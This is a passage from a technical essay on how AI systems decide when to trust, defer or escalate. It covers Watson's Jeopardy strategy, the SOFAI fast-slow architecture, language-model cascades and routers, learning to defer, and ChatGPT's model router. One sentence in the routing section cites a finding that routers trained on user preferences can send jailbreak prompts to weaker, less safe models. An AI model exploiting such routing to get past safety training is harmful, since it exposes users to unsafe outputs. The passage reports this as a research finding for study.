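Near the end of a game the threshold could move much further. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its closest opponent had $13,500. Players can at most double their score in the final round, so the opponent could reach $27,000. A wrong answer would leave Watson with $27,200, still more than that, while a right answer would stop the opponent from gaining the $800 needed to catch up. Watson had nothing to lose by guessing, so the optimal threshold was zero. In other positions a mistake could put a certain win at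 risk, so the strategy component prohibited buzzing at any confidence.

A small change in score could greatly change Watson's threshold. With one $2,000 clue left and opponents on $13,000 and $6,600, the threshold was 0.12 if Watson was just behind the leader and 0.65 if it was just ahead. The strategy component found such thresholds by simulating the rest of the game many times. Tesauro and colleagues did not measure the benefit directly, but guessed that these late adjustments added 0.5 to 1 percentage point to Watson's chance of winning.

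### Toronto

Watson couldn't decline to answer a Daily Double, a hidden clue that only the player who finds it may answer, after placing a bet. It estimated its chance of answering correctly from its results on earlier clues in the category and used that estimate to set the bet. In one practice game, the bet that gave it the best chance of winning the game was $5 at a confidence of 45%, about $9,300 at 75% and its full $11,000 at 85%. In simulations, using these estimates instead of a fixed confidence raised Watson's win rate from 64% to 67%. A trust value can therefore be useful even when the system can't defer, if the system can still change the stakes.

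Final Jeopardy, the last clue of each game, also requires an answer from everyone. In the first game of the televised match, the category was US Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", and IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that the five question marks indicated low confidence.

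Watson lost its bet, but it had risked only $947, less than 3% of its $36,681. The scores afterwards were $35,734 for Watson, $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings (Heussner, 2011, *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy!' Match*).

Contestants place this bet before they see the clue, so Watson's low confidence in Toronto came too late to affect its small bet. Watson based the bet on the state of the match and a forecast of its own accuracy. Tesauro and colleagues explain that it made this forecast from the category title alone, and they list US Cities among the categories where the forecast was unusually low. Reporters nevertheless connected the bet to Watson's doubt about Toronto. According to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, Watson bet intelligently because its confidence was about 30%.

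The 30% figure is doubtful. Other accounts put Toronto at about 13% and Chicago, the second choice, at about 11%. The 30% may have been the forecast from the category title, though eWeek doesn't identify it that way. With either figure, Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at the default threshold. Once it had placed the bet, though, a weak guess was better than a blank, because a blank would have lost the same $947 as a wrong answer. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* reports that earlier in the game Watson had to answer a Daily Double at 32% confidence and got it right.

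The error also shows how a sensible weight can fail on a particular clue. *Jeopardy!* categories are often puns or only loosely related to the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. This time the category was literal, and the words "US cities" appeared nowhere else. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told eWeek that Watson would have favoured American cities more if the clue itself had asked for one. There are also several Torontos in the United States, and the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League.

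### Other kinds of questions

Even within Jeopardy, different kinds of clue needed different weights. IBM used separate models for puzzles, dates, several other kinds of clue, and Final Jeopardy, whose clues differ from the rest in topic and complexity. Rare kinds had too few examples to train a model from scratch, so DeepQA started from the general model's score and learned a correction.

Ferrucci and colleagues report that in 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried DeepQA on questions from a question-answering competition run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). TREC questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, but DeepQA answered only about 35% of them correctly, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. The team then added components from two older systems built for TREC and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, and accuracy rose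 above 60%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, close to Watson's accuracy on *Jeopardy!*.

The initial drop fits the view that learned weights hold only for questions like the training clues, but the team both changed the weights and introduced new components, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Moving to TREC was also fairly easy, because its questions were general and factual and came with enough known answers for retraining, which a hospital or a law firm might not have. The published results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the confidences were still calibrated on the new questions.

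## A fast solver, a slow solver and a metacognitive module (SOFAI)

Watson gave no answer when its confidence was too low. A system with more time can instead pass the problem to a slower, more thorough method. Its trust manager has to judge whether a better answer is worth the wait. In research on cognitive architectures, this judgement is part of metacognition.

A cognitive architecture is a general design for an AI agent. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as a fixed set of building blocks from which developers make agents with abilities close to a person's. Metacognition is thinking about thinking, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) defines for machines as the processes that let a system monitor and control its own cognitive activity. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*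 (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of cognitive architectures have some form of metacognition. The paper examines 36 that keep records of their own processing and finds no shared benchmarks for comparing them.

### Monitoring from above and from within

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should reason about its own thinking with the same parts it uses for everything else, rather than with extra modules placed on top to watch its reasoning and change its course. The Common Model of Cognition describes what several leading architectures share: a working memory for the current situation, long-term memories for facts and skills, and links to perception and movement. Under the proposal, working memory only has to hold three more kinds of information: reports on the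 state of each module, records of past reasoning, and imagined situations marked as unreal.

In one of their examples, an agent plays the word game Wordle. Its memory returns "tripe", with a report that the word is uncommon. The agent searches its memories of past games and finds none with that answer, but it gets a second report that the word is very familiar. An uncommon word is most likely familiar because it was a previous answer, so the agent rejects it.

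With this design, whatever the agent learns about reasoning in general can also improve its reasoning about itself. The drawback for trust management is that both kinds of reasoning share the same flaws, so a gap in memory that leads to a wrong answer may also keep the agent from noticing the mistake. Laird and colleagues illustrate the proposal with examples but report no experiments, so it is unclear which design would catch more errors.

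Soar, one of the architectures behind the Common Model, already detects when an agent can't choose or carry out its next step. Possible next steps are called operators. Soar's manual lists three kinds of impasse: the agent has no operator to choose from, has several but no basis for choosing among them, or has chosen one but lacks the knowledge to carry it out. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. A chess agent with no clear best move can use the substate to try candidate moves on copies of the position and compare the results. Soar can store the solution as a new rule, a process that *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) calls chunking. ACT-R doesn't report such failures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that ACT-R's working memory has no place for the status of its search for an action.

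An impasse shows that knowledge is missing, not that it is wrong. If one bad rule strongly favours a losing chess move, there is no tie, so no impasse occurs. To catch that mistake, the system needs an estimate of how good the chosen action is.

### SOFAI's control algorithm

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture from IBM Research and several universities, makes such estimates. It is inspired by Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which divides human thought into a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A fast solver relies on past experience, a slow solver reasons through each problem, and a metacognitive module chooses between their answers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* gives a practical reason for this separation: developers can add or remove solvers without having to give each one information about the others.

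The fast solver always goes first, and the slow solver runs only if the module calls it. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, applied this design to crossing a grid one move at a time. Each move goes through these steps:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and gives its confidence.
2. The module accepts the move if it passes three checks. The system must have chosen a move in this cell more than 200 times before, the reward so far on this run must be more than 0.8 times the usual reward on reaching this cell, and the confidence must be above 0.4.
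3. If any check fails, the module considers the slow solver. If it has used the slow solver in this cell at most once, it picks between the two solvers at random.
4. Otherwise it works out the slow solver's cost, which is the solver's average time per move divided by the time left for the run. If the cost is above 1, there isn't enough time, and the module takes the fast solver's move.
5. If there is time, the module calculates how much more reward it expects from the slow solver than from the proposed move. It divides this gain by the cost and calls the slow solver if the result is above a threshold.

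Two details weaken this version. Ganapini and colleagues set the last threshold to 0, so any positive gain was enough, however long the slow solver took. Its time therefore mattered only when it couldn't finish at all. The check on past reward also seems to favor worse runs. Every move on the grid loses points, so rewards before the goal are negative. If the average is −100, a better run at −50 has a ratio of 0.5 and fails the check, while a worse run at −200 has a ratio of 2 and passes. The code may handle the signs differently.

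Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, revised the algorithm. The module now calculates a trust value for the fast solver:

trust = min(confidence, share of its past moves that broke no constraint)

It accepts the fast solver's move if the trust value is above a setting called risk aversion and the reward so far is at least 0.95 times the average. Otherwise it calculates the slow solver's cost as before. In a small share of cases it then picks a solver at random, to keep gathering experience with both. In the rest, it calls the slow solver if

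expected gain ≥ cost − reflection

The module sets the reflection term between runs by reviewing earlier ones. In one set-up, after every 25 new runs, it rebuilt the latest fifth of its stored runs with the slow solver alone. If the rebuilt runs were better, the term rose, which made later calls to the slow solver more likely.

Suppose risk aversion is 0.8 and the fast solver proposes a diagonal move with a confidence of 0.9. Of its past moves, 70% were free of violations, so the trust value is 0.7 and the module considers the slow solver. That solver takes 20 milliseconds per move on average, and 100 milliseconds remain, so its cost is 0.2. On a scale that makes rewards comparable with cost, the module estimates a reward of −0.7 for the proposed move and −0.4 for the slow solver. The gain of 0.3 exceeds the cost of 0.2, so the module runs the slow solver.

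With only 50 milliseconds left, the cost would be 0.4 and the module would take the diagonal move. A reflection term of 0.15 would lower the required gain to 0.25 and reverse that decision. With 15 milliseconds left, the slow solver couldn't finish, and no expected gain would be large enough to justify using it.

In Chow's rule, the penalty for deferring was a constant D. Here it rises as time runs out, so the system accepts worse moves late in a run than early. That makes sense if a late answer is worthless, but it is riskier if the last moves are the dangerous ones, as when a robot docks.

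### Results on the grid

The 2022 grid has 9 by 9 cells, and the agent can move to any of up to eight neighbouring cells. The agent loses 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Constraints can forbid particular cells, cell colours or directions of movement. One move in ten fails and takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell. The agent doesn't know the constraints or where the goal is.

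The fast solver chooses the move with the best record in the current cell. The slow solver follows a psychological model of how people choose among several options. It has two scores for every move, one for respecting the constraints and one for reaching the goal quickly. It uses one score at a time, switching at random, and builds up a preference for each move until one preference crosses a threshold. The scores come from earlier training on the grid with and without its constraints, so the slow solver starts with information that the fast solver has to learn.

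For the 2025 results, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues averaged 500 runs on each of ten random grids. They weakened the fast solver by making it choose some moves at random. The slow solver alone averaged a reward of −208 and took 236 milliseconds per run.

| Fast solver's random moves | Reward, fast solver alone | Reward, SOFAI | Time per run, SOFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,245 | −213 | 207 ms |
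| 75% | −1,280 | −179 | 148 ms |
| 50% | −721 | −146 | 110 ms |
| 25% | −453 | −121 | 70 ms |
| 0% | −622 | −156 | 100 ms |

In four of the five rows, SOFAI earned more than either solver alone and took less time than the slow one. The combination can beat both solvers because the fast solver learns from good moves the slow solver has made, which it can't do when it runs alone. Some randomness also helps the fast solver, which otherwise gets stuck in loops.

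A second set of experiments in the same paper did not reproduce the gain in reward. These experiments varied the tolerance in the reward check, switched reflection on and off, and used grids with three or four forbidden directions. SOFAI earned more than the slow solver alone in only one of 60 combinations, and by less than two points. In one typical case with four forbidden directions, SOFAI averaged a reward of −196 in 34 milliseconds, while the slow solver averaged −158 in 101 milliseconds. The evidence that SOFAI saves time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes better decisions.

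The systems also shifted from slow to fast solving as they gained experience. In the 2022 experiment, the fast solver overtook the slow one after about 450 runs. In 2025, this took about 150 runs with the fast solver that made no random moves, and almost no runs with the one that made 25% of its moves at random. When the fast solver was completely random, the module relied mostly on the slow solver throughout, and even more so after about 250 runs. This is good evidence that the module can recognise a useless component from its results, which a system with fixed priorities, such as the subsumption architecture, can't do.

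### Confidence and past performance

One objection to SOFAI is that it uses the fast solver's own confidence to decide how far to trust that solver. When the solver picks a wrong move, its confidence in that move may be wrong too.

The 2022 formula bears this out. The confidence in a move is

c = 1 / (1 + e^−((r − 0.5)/σ))

where r is the share of visits to the cell on which the system chose that move, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards that followed. This measures habit and consistency. A move that the system chose on 80% of visits, and that cost almost exactly 54 points every time, gets a confidence close to 1. When rewards vary, the formula gives a value near 0.5 for any move. The confidence can't fall to the threshold of 0.4 once σ exceeds about 1.2, and a single 50-point penalty in a hundred visits already raises σ to about 5. The check would then pass almost everything.

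The 2025 version takes the minimum of confidence and past performance, which limits the effect of overconfidence. If 60% of the fast solver's past moves were clean, its trust value can't exceed 0.6, however high its confidence. But the 60% is an average over every kind of situation, so it can't be used to tell which moves are bad. It also covers only moves that the module let through, so it may overstate the solver's performance.

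The record also reacts slowly to change. Suppose 950 of the fast solver's first 1,000 moves were clean, and then the constraints change so that every move breaks one. The solver would make 188 bad moves before its record fell below 0.8. The check on the current run's reward should react sooner, since it uses only that run's data.

The published results barely test the trust value. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compared risk aversion settings of 0 and 1. The higher setting cut violations from 1.75 to 0.94 per run and raised the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%. But at 1 the trust value can never be high enough to skip the comparison of gain and cost, and at 0 it almost always is. The reward and its standard deviation at the higher setting also match the 25% row of the table, so the main results probably used that setting too.

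The module therefore mostly used a more detailed record, the average reward of each move in each cell. This answers the objection much better, because it concerns the decision at hand and comes from actual outcomes. It works on a 9 by 9 grid, which has only 544 combinations of cell and move, each of which can recur many times. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their design assumed enough experience with exactly the same problem, which a system that answers questions or repairs software seldom has.

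### A checker in place of confidence

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and later versions of SOFAI use this. One version solves planning problems, such as finding a sequence of actions that stacks blocks in a given order. A language model proposes a plan, and a validator simulates it and counts how many goals the plan achieves. If the plan isn't fully correct, the metacognitive module calls a conventional planner, provided it estimates from similar problems that there is enough time.

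*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a pair of language models. The fast solver was Granite 3.3 8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the slow solver was DeepSeek R1 8B, a model trained to reason at length. As in a cascade of language models, the fast solver goes first, but if its answer fails a check, the metacognitive module sends the errors back to it for another attempt, up to 15 times in some tests. The module calls the slow solver only if the attempts run out or stop improving.

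One task was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The checker calculated the share of connections whose ends had different colours and listed the rest. The other task was fixing bugs in short programs, and its checker was a set of tests.

| Task | Solved by reasoning model alone | Solved by SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
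| Debugging Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging C++ | 40% | 73% |

The combined system, SOFAI-LM, was also faster on all three. These are large differences, though both models are small and much weaker than today's leading ones. The comparison also favours the combined system, which got repeated attempts with feedback while the reasoning model got one attempt without any. On graph colouring, a fallback that solves 2% of problems can't account for much of the 42%, so most of the benefit must come from the checker and the retries. In debugging, the module's feedback included details of a failed test, and the same tests determined the final score, so some repairs might fail on other inputs.

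Information from the failed attempts helped the reasoning model in debugging but hurt its performance in graph colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a nearly correct program needs only a local repair, whereas a bad colouring may have to be redone from the start.

A checker also has to suit the question. One that counts connected nodes that share a colour can quickly confirm a proposed colouring, but it can't show whether the model is right when the model answers that no colouring exists.

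### Planning a robot's path

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, September 2026) applies the same approach to robots that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The fast solver is a neural network trained on successful paths from the slow solver. The metacognitive module simulates the network's proposed path and accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise, the module calls the slow solver if the time budget is large enough for the problem's estimated difficulty. If the slow solver also fails, the module returns the best path it has from the network.

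Yan and colleagues tried two slow solvers. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a sequence of future movements. A control barrier function (CBF) adjusts just the next movement, by enough to keep the robot clear of obstacles, which takes much less computation. The results cover 3,000 simulated problems, and path quality is scored from 0 to 1 for short length, smoothness and distance from obstacles.

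| Planner | Success | Mean time | Path quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 230 ms | 0.60 |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5,708 ms | 0.84 |
| Network, then MPC | 85.1% | 4,979 ms | 0.78 |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 657 ms | 0.80 |
| Network, then CBF | 84.1% | 983 ms | 0.73 |

Trying the network first reduced the time by 13% with MPC and increased it by 50% with CBF. A calculation explains most of the difference. If the network takes time F and solves a share q of the problems, and the slow solver takes time S, the average time is F + (1 − q)S. This is less than S only if q > F/S. With the averages in the table, the network has to solve more than 4% of problems to save time with MPC, and more than 35% with CBF.

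Even this is optimistic, because the problems the network solves tend to be easy for the slow solver too. In the MPC version, the network's paths were good enough on about 28% of the problems, which by the formula should have cut the mean time to about 4,300 milliseconds. On open maps with a few large obstacles, time fell from 3,439 to 1,473 milliseconds. On long slalom courses it rose slightly, because the network rarely succeeded and running it added time. Across all maps, the slowest tenth of problems took at least 8,086 milliseconds, up from 7,092. A robot with a strict deadline might do better with MPC alone, despite its higher average time.

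The shift towards fast solving depended on which method the network imitated. After practice on 500 problems of each kind, a network trained on CBF's solutions raised its success rate on new problems from 36% to 50%. One trained on MPC's solutions improved only from 26% to 30%, and its success rate on courses with a series of walls fell from 13% to 4%. MPC's paths often depend on a route planned far ahead, which is hard to copy for a network whose input covers only its surroundings.

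Yan and colleagues also tried giving MPC the network's rejected path as a starting point, which saved no time overall and made MPC fail more often on the hardest maps. The network's confidence might have shown which rejected paths were worth reusing, but they left it out because it was not a reliable enough sign that a path was feasible. The simulated check does not rely on that confidence, but its accuracy depends on the map and the model of the robot's motion. If an obstacle is missing from the map, the module will accept a path that runs through the obstacle.

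## Routing questions among language models

SOFAI's language-model version used a checker to judge whether a small model's answer was good enough. Most chatbot questions have no checker, but each one still requires a choice between a cheap model and a strong one. That choice greatly affects cost. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the fees for commercial models could differ by a factor of 100.

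A router chooses which model will answer a question before any model has answered it. A cascade gets an answer from a cheap model first, and passes the question to a stronger model if the trust value of that answer is too low. Routing avoids generating answers that are then discarded, but the router has to predict from the question alone how well each model would do. According to *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026), methods for building routers typically assume a large record of how the models did on earlier questions.

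### A cascade in numbers

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per question and the strong one 20 cents. The cascade keeps the cheap model's answer to 70% of questions, and 97% of those answers are right. It sends the other 30% of questions to the strong model, which gets 80% of them right.

| Questions | Share | Cost per question | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70% | 1 cent | 97% |
| Passed on | 30% | 21 cents | 80% |
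| All | 100% | 7 cents | 91.9% |

Using the strong model alone would cost 20 cents per question. Even if it got every kept question right, it would beat the cascade by only 2.1 percentage points. Running it on 100 kept questions would cost $20 and correct at most three answers, or at least $6.67 per correction. Suppose the cheap model would have been right on 40% of the questions passed on. Spending the same $20 to run the strong model on 100 of those questions then yields 40 more right answers, at 50 cents each.

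This cascade saves money as long as it keeps more than 1/20, or 5%, of the cheap model's answers, according to the formula for SOFAI's path planners. That threshold is easy to meet, but keeping the accuracy is harder because it depends on the trust value. If the cascade kept a random 70% of the answers, it would still cost 7 cents per question, but accuracy would drop to about 84% (assuming that the strong model also gets 97% of the kept questions right). An operator who monitored only the cost would not notice that the trust value had stopped working.

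A router that sorted the questions as well as the cascade would cost 6.7 cents, because it would not run the cheap model on the hard ones. The saving is small, and a router has less information to sort with. If the cheap model cost 10 cents, the gap would be wider, with the router costing 13 cents and the cascade 16.

A cascade's cost also depends on which questions it receives. In a week of hard questions, when the cascade keeps only 30% of the cheap answers, the mean cost rises from 7 to 15 cents. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) therefore argues that cascades are a poor fit for strict budgets.

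### From FrugalGPT to the 2026 benchmarks

FrugalGPT was the first cascade built for commercial language models. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a small language model, DistilBERT, reads the question and the answer and scores the answer's quality. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade stops. An optimiser chooses the order of the models and the threshold for each one.

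Chen and colleagues reported that FrugalGPT could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. The saving was smaller in a worked example on HEADLINES, a set of financial news headlines, where FrugalGPT matched GPT-4's accuracy at 80% lower cost.

RouteLLM, a router from Ong and colleagues, chooses between two models and was trained on data about which of two answers people preferred. Preferences are easier to collect than verified answers, but people can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Kassem and colleagues that routers trained on preferences can route by a question's category and send jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models. A router should not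 base its trust in a model on how well the model is expected to answer when the model should refuse the request.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) puts the router's problem in mathematical form. Let qᵢ(x) be the quality of model i's answer to question x and cᵢ(x) its cost. The router picks the model with the highest value of

qᵢ(x) − λcᵢ(x)

where λ is the amount of quality that one cent has to buy. The operator sets λ on past questions so that the average cost stays within the budget. With λ = 0.005 and the prices above, an easy question on which the cheap model has a 95% chance of being right and the strong one 97% gives 0.945 against 0.87, so it goes to the cheap model. A hard one with chances of 40% and 80% gives 0.395 against 0.70 and goes to the strong model.

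The same paper introduces cascade routing, which makes this choice again after each answer, with stopping as one of the options. It did consistently better than routing or cascading alone, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on how good the quality estimates were, since a router can only estimate q.

Later tests suggest that those guesses are still poor. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on more than 400,000 records from 21 datasets and 33 models. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All fell far short of an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. They fell short mainly because they failed to find the model that could answer the question. Adding many more models helped little.

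I find this more informative than the savings reported for single methods, because every router was tested on the same questions with the same models. It also doesn't show that routing is useless. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) learns by trial and error when to stop and which model to call, without estimating quality first. Its main comparison is with Avengers-Pro, the strongest openly described router in *LLMRouterBench*. I derived the GPT-5 row below from the reported differences.

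| System | Performance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro, low cost | 59.10% | 16.12 |
| RLCascadeRouter, low cost | 59.11% | 10.64 |
| GPT-5 alone | 65.1% | about 125 |
| Avengers-Pro, high cost | 67.22% | 107.88 |
| RLCascadeRouter, high cost | 67.29% | 85.41 |
| RLCascadeRouter, highest performance | 68.08% | 108.07 |

RLCascadeRouter scored about two points higher than GPT-5 and cost a third less. Compared with Avengers-Pro, it saved 34% at the low end and 21% at the high end, but its best score was only 0.15 points higher. The progress is mostly in cost. The last gain in performance, from 67.29% to 68.08%, raised the cost by 27%.

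### Learning to defer

FrugalGPT scores the answer from a cheaper model. If the score is low, it passes the question to the next model, even if that model would do no better. Learning to defer addresses this problem by training the deferral rule together with the first model, on examples that include answers from the second decider, which can be a larger model or a person.

For each training question x, let e_h be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let e_m be the same for the second decider. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Asking the second decider costs c, on a scale where a mistake costs 1. Training looks for the model and the rule that together minimise the average of

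(1 − r(x)) e_h + r(x) (e_m + c)

In words, the system pays for the model's mistakes on the questions it keeps, and for the second decider's mistakes plus the fee on the questions it hands over. The best rule defers when

P(second decider right | x) − c > P(model right | x)

The learned rule is Chow's rule with a cost of deferring that changes from question to question. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of two questions, one about tax and one about chemistry. The second decider is right on 95% of tax questions but only 50% of chemistry questions, and the fee for using it is 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the system would hand over both questions. With the learned rule, it hands over the tax question, because the second decider's accuracy minus the fee is 0.90, which is more than 0.60. It keeps the chemistry question, because the same calculation gives only 0.45.

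Training the two together also changes what the model learns. A small model may lack the capacity to learn both tax and chemistry well, and since the second decider already handles tax, the model gains more by learning chemistry. The gating network in a mixture of experts divides work in a similar way, but all the experts learn during training, while the second decider here stays fixed.

Each answer counts as either 0 or 1 mistakes, so the usual training methods, which follow slopes, can't minimise the number of mistakes directly and minimise a smooth substitute instead. A substitute is Bayes-consistent if minimising it leads, with enough data, to the best rule for the original objective. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) studies such substitutes and also scores older cascades by adding their error rate and mean cost. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice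 questions about everyday knowledge, it ran FrugalGPT's method with three Qwen models that cost 0, 0.05 and 0.06. The error rate was 0.2195 and the mean cost 0.0351, for a total of 0.2546. A call that costs 0.05 lowers this total only if it reduces the chance of a mistake by more than five percentage points.

Learning to defer has a weakness, which is that its rule fits only one particular second decider. If a provider replaces the strong model with one that is better at chemistry and worse at tax, the system keeps sending it tax questions until someone collects the new model's answers and retrains the system.

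### ChatGPT's router

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of people with a router that chose which model answered each question. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on how often answers were correct and on two signals that don't measure correctness directly: when users switched models by hand and which responses they preferred.

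OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the switcher broke at launch, according to Information Age. VentureBeat reports that the switcher sent prompts to the wrong models. OpenAI had removed the older models at the same time, so users who got a poor answer couldn't go back to the model they knew. Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

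Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also fixed the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab has studied routers, told Fortune that routers can give inconsistent results. Jiaxuan You believed, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models.

GPT-5's router brought reasoning models to people who had never chosen them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the use of these models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. This increase doesn't show that the router sent the right questions to them.

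In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second use of routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). At first, messages that showed acute distress went to reasoning models. But the best model for a message can change when one of the models is updated. On October 3, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the fast model, found that it now did as well as the reasoning model on such messages, and began sending them there because it was quicker.

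OpenAI then withdrew difficulty-based routing in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that it ended for users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan on December 11, 2025. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice", and those users got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. In June 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got a setting to turn automatic switching on or off. In August, OpenAI carried out part of its plan, stated in the GPT-5 system card, to merge the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and reasoned replies, and that they could set the amount of thinking with a slider. On September 14, OpenAI retired automatic switching for them too.

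OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and its pages for organisations give the position in late 2026:

| Plan | Does ChatGPT add thinking by itself? |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, but users can select "Think" |
| Plus and Pro | No, users set the level |
| Business | Yes, and a setting controls it |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |

OpenAI explained in October that on Plus and Pro, even typing "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. The company kept the routing that protects users and dropped most of the routing that guessed how hard a question was. This gives people control and works well for those who know that a question is hard, but those who don't know get the quick answer, which the router was meant to prevent.

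Automatic choice also remains in OpenAI's products, where an agent may work for hours without a user there to move the slider. In November 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reported that dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, would pick a model for each task and could use several on one job.

### Where the trust value comes from

A cascade needs a trust value for a piece of text, and there are four common sources. One is the probability that a language model calculates for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Token probabilities require no extra computation and work best when a single token is the whole answer, as in the multiple-choice tests that Mariya ran. In longer answers, they depend on the choice of wording as well as on whether the answer is true. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.36, although the model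 may have had several good ways to phrase the same fact. Some commercial providers don't return these probabilities.

A system can get a stated confidence from any model by prompting for it. But some models are much more overconfident than others, so an operator can't reuse one model's threshold for another.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Agreement-Based Cascading, by Kolawole and colleagues, passes a question on when a group of models disagrees, and needs no training. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* adapted this method to several answers from one small model. Generating five answers per question would raise the cost of the cascade above from 7 cents to 11, assuming it still kept 70% of the questions. Checking for agreement also misses any mistake that the model makes every time, and different models often share mistakes too,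 as the tests on Colombian law showed.

The last source is a separate judge, such as FrugalGPT's scorer. It learns from answers marked right or wrong, so of the four sources it most directly estimates whether an answer is correct. But someone has to mark those answers, and the scores may be unreliable on new kinds of questions. A large judge can also cost as much to run as the strong model it is meant to avoid calling. AutoMix, by Aggarwal and colleagues, avoids the extra model by having the cheap model check its own answer, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Because this check is unreliable, AutoMix treats its result as noisy evidence when choosing the next step. AutoMix cut costs by more than 50%.

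These results come from different models and questions, so we can't use them to rank the four sources. I would start with a small trained judge where marked answers exist and with agreement where they don't. Either way, I would plot the risk-coverage curve on the operator's own questions before setting a threshold.

### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also make the cascade's decision easier by declining to answer when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Its index is the average score times 100. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. At that time, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong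 answer than a right one.

The leading models have since improved a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its two figures imply that about 24% of its answers were wrong, so it guessed on roughly 73% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. A model can have a high index despite a high hallucination rate, because each right answer offsets a wrong one.

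Suppose a cascade passes a question on only when its first model abstains, and that model can't answer 30 questions out of 100. If it answers 73% of those wrongly instead of abstaining, which is Fable 5.1's rate, about 22 wrong answers get through and eight questions go to the next model. At 12%, the second-lowest rate on the leaderboard, about four wrong answers get through and 26 questions go on. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the lowest rate listed, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. An operator also has to look at accuracy, because a first model that abstains on nearly everything saves no money.

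## Monitors that can slow or stop a taxiing aircraft

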